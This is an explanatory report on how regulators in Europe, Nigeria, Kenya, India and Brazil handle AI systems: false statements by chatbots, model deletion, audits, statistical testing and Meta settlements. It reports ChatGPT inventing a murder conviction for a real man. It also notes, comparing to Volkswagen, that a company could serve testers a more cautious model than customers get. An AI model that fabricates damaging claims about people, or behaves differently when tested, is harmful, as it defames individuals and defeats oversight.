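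The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Austria's regulator tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that it was not solely responsible for the case. In January 2025, the case reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. It was still pending in December 2025.

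A more serious case followed in March 2025. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence, Fortune (2025) reported. The crimes and the sentence were invented, though some details in the answer resembled his real life. noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it would stop producing inaccurate results. This case also moved to Ireland and was still pending in late November 2026.

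By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT no longer repeated the story. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version it had since improved with web search. noyb also attributed the change to web search, but suspected that the data behind the false story was still in the training set. For Holmen, search may have been a better remedy than deletion, because it lets the chatbot find accurate information about him. But it protects him only in products that use search, and it would not help someone if the web had no information about them or contained the same falsehood.

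OpenAI might argue that an invented story is not personal data. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* suggests that this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. The distinction is sensible because a user who asks for a crime story about her neighbor knows that it is fiction, while Holmen asked a factual question and received what looked like a factual answer.

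Italy's regulator obtained a more general remedy than any of these complainants. In April 2023, as a condition for letting ChatGPT return to the country, it required OpenAI to offer people a way to have false data corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because Italy lacked jurisdiction, PPC Land reported. The law firm ADVANT Nctm notes that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, so it did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

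In the United States, people have mostly used defamation law instead. In May 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court ruled this way partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. The accuracy principle in data protection law does not require proof that anyone believed a false statement, so the accountant in Lagos could have a claim even though Walters's failed.

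### Orders to delete a model

Deleting a model removes everything it learned, whether or not the data was collected lawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission has required this several times under consumer and children's privacy law. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models developed with users' photographs. In 2022 it imposed similar terms on WW International, whose weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. It did the same in 2023 to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition in shops. These were specialized systems, much easier to replace than a general-purpose language model.

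European regulators can impose remedies ranging from a fine to erasure of the dataset or the model itself, according to Fox Rothschild's (2024) summary of the EDPB's opinion on AI models. The regulator has to consider whether erasure is proportionate, including whether retraining is possible. Destroying a language model that millions of people use because it reveals one person's phone number would surely fail that test if a filter could block the number. Deletion makes more sense for a model whose only function depends on the violation, such as one built to recognize faces from photographs that a company had no right to use.

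A regulator that finds training unlawful may still choose a milder order. On 17 November 2026, Belgium's regulator announced a decision against an app for creating personalized chatbots, which had trained its models on users' sensitive conversations without their explicit consent. Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD* gives the company four months to make its use of this data lawful, with penalties of up to €2,000 per day of delay. The announcement does not mention deleting or retraining the models.

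No regulator in Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, India or South Africa appears to have ordered a company to correct, retrain or delete a trained model. Brazil's orders to Meta and X restricted future training, its order on Grok concerned outputs, and Kenya's Worldcoin judgment dealt with stored data.

Regulators in Brazil and Nigeria can probably do more. Article 52 of Brazil's LGPD lets the ANPD order the deletion of personal data involved in a violation, which could include a model's weights if the ANPD accepted that they contain such data. The ANPD can also prohibit processing, so it could stop a company from using a model in Brazil without deciding whether the weights contain personal data. A foreign developer might ignore an order to destroy its model, but a ban on offering the model in Brazil would be harder to ignore. Nigeria's commission can order a company to remedy a violation and to account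 for the profits from it.

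## Audits and inspections by regulators

Before a regulator can order a company to change or withdraw a model, it needs evidence of what the model does. Data protection laws provide for audits, but people use that word for three different activities. A company may file a yearly return about its own compliance, officials may inspect its records and premises, or someone may test the model itself. For a lender with a chatbot, the difference would look roughly like this:

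| | Who does it | What they examine | What they might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance return | The company, often through a firm it pays | Policies, contracts, security measures | The lender has a contract with the model's developer |
| Inspection | The regulator's officials | Records, computer systems, premises, witnesses | The lender's managers knew about wrong answers in Swahili |
| Model test | The regulator, a researcher or a contractor | Answers or decisions on chosen inputs | The chatbot gets 9% of the Swahili questions wrong |

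Nigeria's regulator collects thousands of audit returns a year. Regulators test AI systems much less often, and the clearest example in these countries is the tests of Grok by Brazil's ANPD.

### Nigeria's yearly returns

Nigeria relies on returns more heavily than the other four countries. Controllers and processors "of major importance" must register with the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, and many must also file a Compliance Audit Return every year. Templars' *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026) lists five areas the return covers: governance, data security, accountability and risk evaluation, transfers abroad, and outside companies that process the data. If the Nairobi lender had a branch in Lagos, its return would describe the chatbot mainly as a flow of data to an American supplier. Only the part on risk evaluation could plausibly cover what the chatbot tells borrowers.

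The lender would have to hire a Data Protection Compliance Organisation, a private firm licensed by the commission, to file the return. The law firm Templars is one. The filing fee for the largest organizations, which hold data on at least 50,000 people, is one million naira, or roughly 700 US dollars.

This system gives the commission far more auditors than it could employ. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 306 licensed firms, up from 138 in 2022. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so a firm that finds too many problems may lose the client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they follow detailed standards for what they must verify.

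Competition between the firms could make this worse by making it easier for a company to find a lenient auditor, though it should also lower fees. Under Nigeria's earlier rules, when someone complained about the firms' "outrageous fees" in SEC Nigeria's *Data Protection Webinar*, the answer was that the market was competitive, with 70 licensees. In November 2026 the commission warned the firms against "sharp practices", according to THISDAY's *Data Protection* (2026).

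Organizations filed 3,451 returns in the 2022–2023 cycle, 4,691 in the next and 3,327 in 2024–2025, a drop of 29% from the peak. Meanwhile, the number of registered organizations rose to 38,661, so returns in the latest cycle equaled about 9% of registrations, although some registered organizations probably did not have to file.

The commission also published a breakdown of 2,224 audits by sector, but did not explain why this total is lower than the number of returns. Finance accounts for 897 and technology for 385. Only 42 came from the public sector, even though government bodies hold some of the country's largest databases. In 2025, the president ordered all federal ministries and agencies to comply with the act. *FG cracks down on data privacy compliance in MDAs* (Nnamani, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the government was again directing them to comply.

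### The figure of 41,000

In an interview that BusinessDay published on 26 October 2026, the commission's head, Vincent Olatunji, said audit filings and registrations for 2026 totalled 41,000, up from 630 when the commission was starting out. He added that this was less than 5% of the expected level. EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level* notes that the interview did not separate filings from registrations or explain how the commission had calculated the expected level.

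Most of the 41,000 are probably registrations. TechCabal gives the same figure, 630, for the number of data processors registered when the commission began. If the 41,000 is a running total that includes the 38,661 organizations registered by the end of 2025, new registrations and audit returns together account for only about 2,300.

The expected level is just as uncertain. If 41,000 is less than 5% of it, the commission must have expected more than 820,000. But Olatunji had earlier said that 500,000 organizations need privacy staff, according to IAPP's *NDPB commissioner discusses need for Nigerian privacy professional development*, and 41,000 is about 8% of that number.

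Counts of past returns don't match either. Vanguard reported just over 8,155 returns to date, but the three cycles in the annual report add up to 11,469. The first two cycles add up to 8,142, so Vanguard's total may leave out the latest one.

By any of these figures, most of the organizations the commission wants to reach have not come forward. But the 41,000 figure does not measure how many companies had an audit in 2026, and none of the figures measures how many audited companies use AI.

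### Kenya's inspectors and India's auditors

Kenya gives its regulator stronger powers to examine companies. Section 23 of the Data Protection Act lets the Data Commissioner periodically audit a company's "processes and systems". A chatbot is surely a system, so an inspector could reasonably ask the lender to run test questions through it while she watched.

During an investigation, the commissioner can also summon witnesses and demand documents. She needs a court warrant to enter and search premises, and anyone who obstructs her commits an offence. If the lender deletes conversations after thirty days, she can ask a court to order the lender to preserve them. The act lets her bring in outside help, which could include a statistician or a machine learning researcher.

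These powers are useful because a company usually knows more about its product than an outsider can discover. Borrowers' complaints, staff emails and records of earlier tests might show that the lender knew about the chatbot's errors in Swahili and launched it anyway. But a Kenyan warrant has no force at the American developer's offices, where the model runs. The lender may have only a contract and its own logs to hand over.

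In 2022 Kenya's regulator announced an audit of about 40 digital lenders after many complaints, mostly about how the lenders obtained and used borrowers' contacts. An inspector can check this by reading an app's permissions and a lender's call records, but would need different skills to check whether a credit model treats applicants fairly.

India will leave most of this work to auditors whom the companies appoint. From May 2027, every significant data fiduciary must appoint an independent data auditor to evaluate whether it complies with the act. A company that breaches this or any other special duty of a significant data fiduciary risks a penalty of up to ₹150 crore (over 15 million US dollars). The act doesn't define independence or require the auditor to know anything about AI.

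Even an excellent auditor could examine only what the law regulates. She could object to a wrong income figure in a loan file, but the act has no general rule against discrimination. If a bank's model approved far fewer women than men from accurate data, she would have little ground for an adverse finding.

India's Data Protection Board, which still had no members in mid-2026, will be able to summon people and inspect data and documents. But it acts mainly on complaints, breach notices and government referrals, and its officers may not seize equipment if that would disrupt a company's daily work. In South Africa, by contrast, anyone can ask the Information Regulator to assess whether a company is processing data lawfully.

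### What testing from outside can prove

A regulator can learn a good deal about a chatbot without a warrant by using it as a customer would. But deciding what to conclude is difficult if nothing goes wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot fails a test, for instance by promising a borrower a discount that doesn't exist. If the tests are independent, the probability that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

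(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

| Tests without a failure | The failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A company that reports 3,000 tests with no failures has shown only that its chatbot probably fails less than about once in 1,000 times. If customers ask it a million questions like those in the tests each day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day.

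The bound also applies only to the kinds of prompt that the testers used. Three thousand clean answers in English are no evidence about how the chatbot answers in Hausa. If the testers divide their 3,000 questions equally among 30 topics, 100 clean answers on a topic rule out only failure rates above about 3% on that topic. Rewording the same ten questions 3,000 times also gives less evidence than asking 3,000 independent questions, because a chatbot that handles one wording well will probably handle the next one too.

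People who want a chatbot to misbehave do not pick their prompts at random, and once one of them finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it. A regulator worried about deliberate misuse should pay skilled testers to look for such prompts and treat the rule of three as a guide only to ordinary use.

A failure is easier to interpret than a clean result because it proves that the chatbot can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often it does. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, so a single bad answer should not change a regulator's estimate very much. The answer may still matter legally if it harmed someone or broke a specific order.

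Companies could also behave better for inspectors than for customers. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during the test. An AI company could similarly give known testers a more cautious model. The simplest precaution is to test through ordinary accounts, as the ANPD's inspectors did when they used the free versions of Grok.

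An inspector would get the best evidence by combining a test with an inspection. She could draw 3,000 conversations at random from the lender's logs, instead of inventing questions, and check the answers against the loan terms. If she found no false promises, the bound of 1 in 1,000 would apply to the questions borrowers actually asked in that period, in whatever mix of languages they used. The logs contain personal data, so she would need to remove names and limit who could read them. She would also have to repeat the check when the developer replaced the model.

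### Testing a lender for discrimination

To detect discrimination, a regulator has to compare groups, because each refusal may look reasonable on its own. For example, a lender's model might approve 300 of 500 male applicants (60%) and 240 of 500 female applicants (48%). If the model were equally likely to approve men and women, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 7,000 such audits. With 50 applicants in each group, the same percentages would be weak evidence, since chance would produce such a gap nearly a quarter of the time.

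A gap that is not due to chance can still have an innocent explanation. The same 1,000 applications might look like this when the auditor separates them by income:

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 200 of 250 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Lower income | 100 of 250 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All applicants | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

Within each income group, the model approves men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because more of the women in this example have low incomes. The lender could argue that income is a fair thing to consider, and many people would agree.

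But the same table would look much worse if its rows were "rarely changes SIM card" and "often changes SIM card". The lender would then have to show that SIM changes predict repayment, and that it could not get nearly the same accuracy from a factor less closely tied to sex. Even when the source of a gap is clear from the numbers, someone still has to decide whether that source is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

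An outside tester can send pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, which works well for finding a model that uses sex directly. This test would find nothing in the example above, because the model gives the same answer to a man and a woman with the same income. Fictitious applicants are also hard to create because lenders check identities. To produce the table, an auditor needs the lender's real applications and decisions, and usually needs legal power to demand them.

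### Brazil's unused audit power

Brazil's law contains the most specific power of this kind. Article 20 of the LGPD requires a company to explain the criteria behind an automated decision but lets it withhold trade secrets. If the company withholds them, the ANPD may audit the automated processing for discrimination. Officials can examine the model and its results without revealing to competitors how it works. Credit bureaus would be an obvious place to start, since the STJ has allowed them to keep their formulas secret.

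The ANPD does not appear to have used this power since the law took effect in 2020. It could have conducted an audit without publicizing it, but none of its published decisions seems to rest on one.

The audit power is easy to neglect because several things must happen before it can be used. Someone has to suspect that a machine made the decision and ask for the criteria, which few rejected borrowers will do. The company then has to refuse and cite trade secrets. Finally, the ANPD has to hear about the refusal and choose to act, because under the article it "may" audit but doesn't have to.

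The technical note on the agency's agenda for 2027 and 2028 suggests another reason. ANPD staff describe some machine learning systems there as black boxes with no simple way to audit them, because even the developers may not know why the system produced a result. This is a serious obstacle to explaining an individual decision but much less of one to finding discrimination, because an auditor can compare approval rates between groups without understanding the model's weights.

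Missing data may be the harder problem. Race would be among the most important things to check in Brazil, but the LGPD treats racial origin as sensitive data, so a lender trying to follow the law may never have recorded it. The auditor would then have to ask a sample of applicants their race or link the loans to another database, and either method creates new privacy risks. The agency's advisory council has asked for rules on using personal data to reduce bias. According to the note, a proposal on preventing bias in automated systems has been added to the new agenda, which was still a draft in the autumn.

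If the ANPD found a gap, it would also have to show that the gap was unlawful. Article 6 prohibits processing for unlawful or abusive discriminatory *purposes*. A lender would answer that its only purpose was to predict who repays. The agency could reply that article 20 refers to discriminatory "aspects", a broader term that would make little sense if only deliberate discrimination counted. This seems the better reading, since companies rarely write down an intention to discriminate and a model has no such intention.

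Article 55-J gives the ANPD a general power to audit companies, or to order audits, as part of its inspections, even if a company has not claimed trade secrecy. Article 20 mainly helps by expressly naming discrimination and by making it harder for a company to withhold a secret formula from inspectors.

### Who would carry out the tests

Whether anyone uses these powers depends partly on money and staff. The five regulators differ in how they are funded and in who would do the technical work:

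| | Resources | Who could test a model |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 200 new specialist posts; financial autonomy since 2026 | Its inspectors, with a superintendence for innovation and technology |
| Nigeria | ₦4.99 billion in compliance revenue in 2025 | Its own staff or the 306 licensed firms |
| Kenya | Money from the National Assembly, grants and donations | Its own staff or outside experts |
| India | A chairperson and four members, once the government appoints them | Mainly auditors whom companies appoint |
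| South Africa | Five members, who also oversee the law on access to information | Its own staff |

Brazil has made the largest change. For years the ANPD relied heavily on staff borrowed from other public bodies. A provisional measure of September 2025 turned it into a regulatory agency and created 200 posts for data protection specialists, and Congress converted the measure into Law 15.352 on 25 February 2026. The agency now has administrative and financial autonomy, and the law on federal regulatory agencies governs how it plans and makes decisions.

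The agency's workload has also grown, because it now enforces a new statute on children's safety online and the decrees on internet companies, as well as the LGPD. By the time of the note, it had finished one of the 19 regulatory projects on its agenda for 2025 and 2026. Staff proposed dropping a planned rule on security measures, partly to free people for more urgent work. The 200 posts will help, but the agency has so many duties that it could easily fill them all without hiring anyone to test credit models.

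Nigeria's compliance revenue has more than tripled from ₦1.5 billion in 2024. Nairametrics' *NDPC says Nigeria's data protection industry now worth N16.2 billion* (2026) describes fees and sanctions as a contribution to federal revenue, so the data protection commission may not be able to spend this money. The revenue still gives the government a reason to want more filings, regardless of their quality.

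In the same year, the commission's recorded investigations fell from 213 to 146, or about one for every 265 registered organizations. Olatunji told a summit in Lagos in November 2026 that the work would be "absolutely impossible" without the commission's partners, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

A shortage of staff is a better excuse for not auditing credit models than for not testing chatbots. A program can send 3,000 questions to a chatbot within hours, and an official who needs one minute to judge each answer can review them all in 50 hours, a little over a working week. Auditing a credit model takes longer because officials have to negotiate access to data, understand the lender's business and defend the result in court.

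Privacy regulators could share the work of auditing lenders with financial regulators, which already employ examiners. Nigeria's deposit insurer has flagged algorithmic bias as a material risk to financial stability, according to Ochube in allAfrica. In a joint audit, bank examiners could judge whether a factor such as SIM changes predicts repayment, while the privacy regulator checked how the lender used applicants' data.

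### The case for and against paper audits

An audit return can be truthful and complete and still miss the behavior that hurts people. The Lagos branch might have a data protection officer, good encryption and a careful contract with the developer, and its chatbot could still mislead one borrower in eleven.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's experience supports this criticism. In its annual report, the commission calls the lack of human review in credit scoring "quite notorious" and says it strongly suspects that many people have been refused benefits without learning the real reason. It attributes this finding to its investigations and enforcement, not to the returns. In the same report, it describes privacy notices as the first and easiest way to recognize an organization that breaks the rules. A notice can show that a company copied its text from someone else, but it is poor evidence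 of how the company's model treats applicants.

Defenders of paper audits can reply that the documents become valuable later, as Worldcoin's impact assessment did in Kenya. A return can be valuable in the same way because it records what a company claimed on a particular date. If a lender declares that an employee reviews every refusal, and a complaint reveals that one employee signs 300 refusals a day, the regulator can challenge the statement as misleading, which is much easier to prove than that the lender's model is unfair.

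This is a good reason to keep the returns, but only if someone checks them. If the commission picked 100 of the 3,327 latest returns at random, each company would have a 3% chance of being checked, which is unlikely to worry many of them. Picking all 100 from the 897 financial-sector audits would raise the chance to 11% in that sector, where automated decisions probably do the most harm.

The forms would also need questions about behavior. The firms that fill them in seem to want more guidance. In a survey in the annual report, 34.6% of respondents ranked the lack of sector-specific guidelines as their main difficulty, although the percentages suggest that only about 26 firms answered. The commission could add a few questions for anyone who uses AI to deal with the public, covering which version of the model the company tested, in which languages, with how many prompts and with how many failures.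 A lender that reported no failures in 20 tests would then be on record as able to rule out only a failure rate above about 14%.

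## What enforcement has produced: fines, settlements and court rulings

After finding a violation, a regulator still has to get the company to comply. Nigeria's data protection commission investigated Meta for 17 months and demanded $32.8 million and a long list of changes in February 2025, but it dropped both demands eight months later.

### Nigeria's settlement with Meta

The commission opened the investigation in September 2023, after a petition from a civil society group. It looked mainly at behavioral advertising, which means choosing ads based on people's online activity. According to allAfrica's *Meta Settles With Nigerian Govt Out of Court* (2025), the commission also accused Meta of illegal data transfers and of failing to file audit reports.

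An advertising system like Meta's is a form of AI, though the case did not concern chatbots. A model uses information such as each user's past clicks and interests to predict how likely they are to respond to each ad. If many Nigerians had been able to refuse this use of their data, the system would have had to choose their ads based on something less personal, such as the subject of the page they were reading. This would have changed how the system treated them, even with the same model weights.

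The commission also ordered Meta to assess how its algorithms affected human rights and Nigeria's democratic development. This order came closest to regulating AI itself, because a ranking system can influence what people read before an election even if it never leaks anyone's data.

Meta asked the Federal High Court in Abuja to suspend the orders, and the judge refused. Meta then sued to have them quashed, arguing that the commission had denied it a fair hearing. On 3 October 2025, the day the court was due to rule, both sides announced they wanted to settle. The court adopted their agreement as its judgment a month later.

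The newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies of the agreement and compared them with the original orders, in a report that appears as allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026). The main differences were:

| Orders of February 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Get express consent for behavioral advertising | Rely on an appropriate legal ground |
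| Assess how algorithms affect human rights and democracy | Meet the act's requirements for impact assessments |
| Explain the risks of profiling, particularly to health, in the privacy policy | Nothing specific |
| Stop sending data abroad without the commission's approval | Have safeguards for transfers |
| Stop collecting data about non-users from users | Nothing specific |
| Pay $32.8 million | Pay the commission's lawyers |

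Some reports, including PPC Land's *Meta settles Nigerian privacy case for $32.8 million*, say that Meta paid the $32.8 million. They are probably wrong. The Nigerian lawyer Olumide Babalola read a certified copy of the settlement and found no payment in it, only a clause releasing Meta from all claims and liabilities. He notes that an undisclosed arrangement remains possible.

The settlement adds almost nothing to the duties that the Nigeria Data Protection Act already imposes. Meta promised only to use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its safeguards. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, told Premium Times there was no strong evidence that Meta now treats Nigerians' data differently. The privacy options Nigerians see are part of a global system that Meta built largely around stricter laws elsewhere.

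The commission's spokesman, Itunu Dosekun, defended the deal as part of an approach that corrects violations instead of relying on fines. A better defense is that the commission might have lost in court. In June 2026 another Nigerian court struck down a ₦60 billion penalty (about $40 million) that the advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reports that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing. Meta had made the same complaint about the data protection commission.

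A risk of losing could justify giving up the money, but it is a weaker reason for giving up everything else. The commission could have given up the $32.8 million in exchange for a published assessment of the advertising algorithms, which would have been a small burden on Meta and given Nigerians new information.

The settlement also bars the commission from starting new proceedings or issuing new orders about the matters it settled, although the commission stated when it announced a joint program with Meta in June 2026 that nothing in the settlement limits its statutory powers. An investigation of how Meta trains its AI on Nigerians' posts would presumably be a new matter, so the commission could still open one.

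The program, called the Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection, will run for two years. allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026) describes public awareness campaigns, research, and training for companies' data protection officers and for the licensed firms that file audit returns. Some of the research may be about AI.

None of the announced activities requires Meta to change a product. Training is useful in a country where many organizations have never heard of their duties, but Meta's support for it is awkward because the people trained may later have to judge companies like Meta.

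### The $220 million WhatsApp case

Nigeria's consumer authority, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), has a separate and much larger case against Meta over the privacy policy that WhatsApp introduced in 2021. After a 38-month investigation with the data protection authorities, the FCCPC fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 and told it to comply with Nigerian law, as JURIST's *Nigeria consumer protection agency fines Meta $220M for data privacy violations* (2024) reported.

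The FCCPC found that WhatsApp had shared users' data with Facebook and others without active, informed consent. According to the law firm Michalsons, the companies had to go back to sharing data as they did in 2016. That could have left Meta's advertising models with less information about WhatsApp users, but the case did not otherwise concern AI.

Meta appealed to a specialized tribunal and lost on nearly every point in April 2025. According to FCCPC (2025), the tribunal upheld the $220 million penalty, added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation, and set aside one order for lack of a legal basis. It rejected Meta's complaint that its hearing was unfair. It also confirmed that a consumer authority can act on privacy even though Nigeria has a data protection regulator.

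In September 2026, more than a year later, Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026) reported that Meta was seeking to settle the penalty out of court with the FCCPC. The FCCPC is in a stronger bargaining position than the data protection commission was, because it already has a judgment in its favor. If it settles, Meta's commitments will matter more than the amount. Unlike another training program, a promise to ask Nigerian WhatsApp users for consent would change what Meta's models learn about them.

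### Lawsuits by Nigerian users

Babalola argued that the $32.8 million settlement left some 60 million Nigerians without redress. But the settlement did not stop them from suing, and he later won such a case himself.

In September 2026 the High Court of Lagos State ruled for six applicants, including an organization, and held that Meta had profiled them for advertising without a legal ground. Meta had argued that the profiling was necessary for its contract with users because they agree to it when they accept the terms of service, but the judge disagreed. The court also held that Meta, not the user, sends the data to servers abroad.

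In a Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, the court ordered Meta to stop unlawfully processing the applicants' data and gave it until 20 November to file an affidavit showing that its operations in Nigeria comply with the act. The applicants received $100,000 in damages, 0.05% of the $200 million they had sought (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*).

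The ruling deals with largely the same issues as the order on consent that the data protection commission gave up, and the court issued it 254 days after the case was filed. But it is a first-instance ruling that Meta can appeal, and the order to stop protects only the applicants, so Meta could comply by changing how its system chooses ads for a handful of accounts. The affidavit may be more important because it must cover all of Meta's processing in Nigeria, although Meta will be describing its own systems.

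The same month, a court in Delta State dismissed another user's $25 million suit against Meta. She had not produced enough evidence that the company had violated her privacy or processed her data unlawfully (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*).

The difference between the two results matters to anyone who wants to sue an AI developer. Meta's terms describe behavioral advertising, so the Lagos applicants could argue mostly about the law. Someone who suspects that a developer trained a model on her messages would have to prove it. A single user can seldom do that from outside the company, but a regulator can demand the company's records.

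### Penalties against companies in Nigeria

The data protection commission has been more successful against companies that operate mainly in Nigeria. In July 2025 it fined the pay-television company MultiChoice Nigeria ₦766 million, about half a million dollars, for processing personal data intrusively and transferring it abroad illegally. The commission had found the company's attempts to fix the problems unsatisfactory, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission issued ruling in investigation into Multichoice*.

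A month later, the commission gave 1,369 organizations 21 days to prove that they complied with the act. Nairametrics' *NDPC probes Temu over alleged breach of 12.7m Nigerians' data* (2026) reports that 795 of them were financial institutions. Some of these probably use models to score customers, but the commission asked for evidence of compliance, not for tests of those models. It has since begun investigating Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping platform.

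The commission has mostly issued statements on AI. In March 2026, after the Grok scandal, it endorsed a joint declaration by data protection authorities on AI-generated images of people (Akintaro, 2026, *NDPC joins 60 global DPAs to tackle AI-generated image abuse*). It does not appear to have ordered any company to change what a model generates.

### Kenya's small penalties and a court's doubt about compensation

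Kenya's regulator, the ODPC, decides far more individual cases than make headlines. Its fines cannot exceed five million shillings, and many are smaller. In September 2023, it fined a school 4.55 million shillings for posting pictures of pupils without their parents' consent, a digital lender 2.975 million for misusing people's contacts, and a Nairobi restaurant 1.85 million for posting a customer's picture.

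It has also relied heavily on compensation, which goes to the person harmed and not to the state. By January 2026 it had issued 184 compensation orders. The sums are modest, but they mean much more than a fine does to a person harassed by a lender.

The High Court cast doubt on this practice on 12 November 2026, in a case described in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* (Rijo, 2026). A woman undressed for an ultrasound at Nutrihealth in May 2023 and then noticed a camera pointing at the examination table. Staff told her it did not work or did not record. By the time police obtained the equipment, the system had overwritten the footage for the hour of her visit. The ODPC ordered the clinic to pay her 1.25 million shillings, about $10,000, and to take the camera down.

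Justice W.F. Andayi set aside the payment because the ODPC had decided the complaint without hearing the parties. The ODPC must reconsider the case in January 2027. The order to remove the camera remains in force.

The judge also found that section 65 of the act gives people a right to compensation but does not state who decides whether they suffered damage. The ODPC takes that power from a 2021 regulation, so the finding could affect every compensation order. He left the regulation's validity to a separate case in which the Attorney General can defend it.

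If a court strikes down the regulation, a borrower with a valid complaint about a lender's model would probably have to sue for damages in an ordinary court, which costs more and takes longer. Companies would also have less reason to settle complaints early. Parliament could fix this by adding one sentence to the act.

The ruling weakens the ODPC's ability to change how an AI system behaves much less. The act itself provides for enforcement notices, the kind of order that survived in the clinic's case. The 2021 regulations also contain the duty to minimize errors and discriminatory effects in automated decisions, and a lender might now challenge that duty in the same way. But its case would be weaker, because section 35 of the act expressly allows further rules to protect people from automated decisions.

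None of the ODPC's fines or compensation orders appears to have changed a model. Worldcoin remains its most important AI-related case.

#### A new commissioner

The ODPC is also about to get a new commissioner. Immaculate Kassait became Kenya's first Data Commissioner in November 2020, for a single six-year term. Ngugi (2026), in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*, reports that the president chose Lydia Chelagat from 152 applicants and that the National Assembly still had to approve her. Chelagat was director of legal services at the country's communications regulator. Her legal experience could help, since many of the disputes ahead will be about whether the ODPC followed a fair procedure.

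In an interview as she left, Kassait said negotiations with multinational technology companies were often "lopsided". She argued that a country that relies on other countries' cloud servers and platforms has little to bargain with. allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026) also reports her concern that organizations feed personal data into AI tools without telling people about the new purpose.

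Her office had at least gained some recognition. allAfrica's *Making Data Protection a National Conversation Was My Key Achievement* (2026) reports that some institutions had answered the office's first letters by asking, "Who are you?"

Local servers would help less with AI than Kassait's remark suggests, because an American developer that stored Kenyan conversations in Nairobi would still design and train the model in the United States. The legal reforms she left unfinished seem more useful. She wanted Kenya to be able to pursue cases abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities gather evidence or enforce measures for another's.

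### India's empty Board

India's Data Protection Board has not issued a fine because it has no members. The IT ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, but a ministry official told Hindustan Times that the government had not finalized the appointments by 14 November. Verma was still questioning the Board's readiness on 26 November, and the government does not appear to have announced any appointments since.

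The government has nonetheless begun giving the Board work. On 14 November the ministry announced an online portal where companies can apply to become consent managers. The Board will assess the applications, according to IANS's *Eligible firms can now apply as consent managers, says govt* (2026).

When Instagram planned to remove end-to-end encryption from messages, a user named Parth Sharma asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to intervene. The government's lawyer objected that Sharma should have gone to the Board, and in April 2026 the judges agreed. They did not rule on privacy, but gave Sharma seven days to file with the Board and the Board fifteen days to hear him and decide.

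Courts everywhere tend to require people to go to a specialized body before a judge, but Indian courts make an exception when that body cannot give an effective remedy. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, points out that a Board without members cannot hear anyone or sign an order. He proposes that judges who send people to the Board let them return to court if it fails to act in time.

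Even if the Board's members had been appointed, Sharma would have had little case under the act, because most of it does not apply until May 2027. The vacancy will do more harm after that date. LiveLaw's *Compliance Without Court* warns that businesses do not know when the Board, which will handle complaints and penalties, will be operating.

The Board will also be small. PAI Platform's *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* (2025) gives its budget for 2026–27 as ₹10 crore (a little over a million US dollars) and attributes the figure to the IT ministry's spending plans. The maximum penalty under the act is 25 times that amount. A company facing such a penalty could easily spend more on its defense than the Board spends in a year.

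#### What Indian courts have done instead

In India, people harmed by AI have gone to court under other laws, and some have won quickly. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court barred companies from using AI tools to clone the voice of the singer Arijit Singh. In September 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of content, some of it made with AI, that exploited the name and image of the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan.

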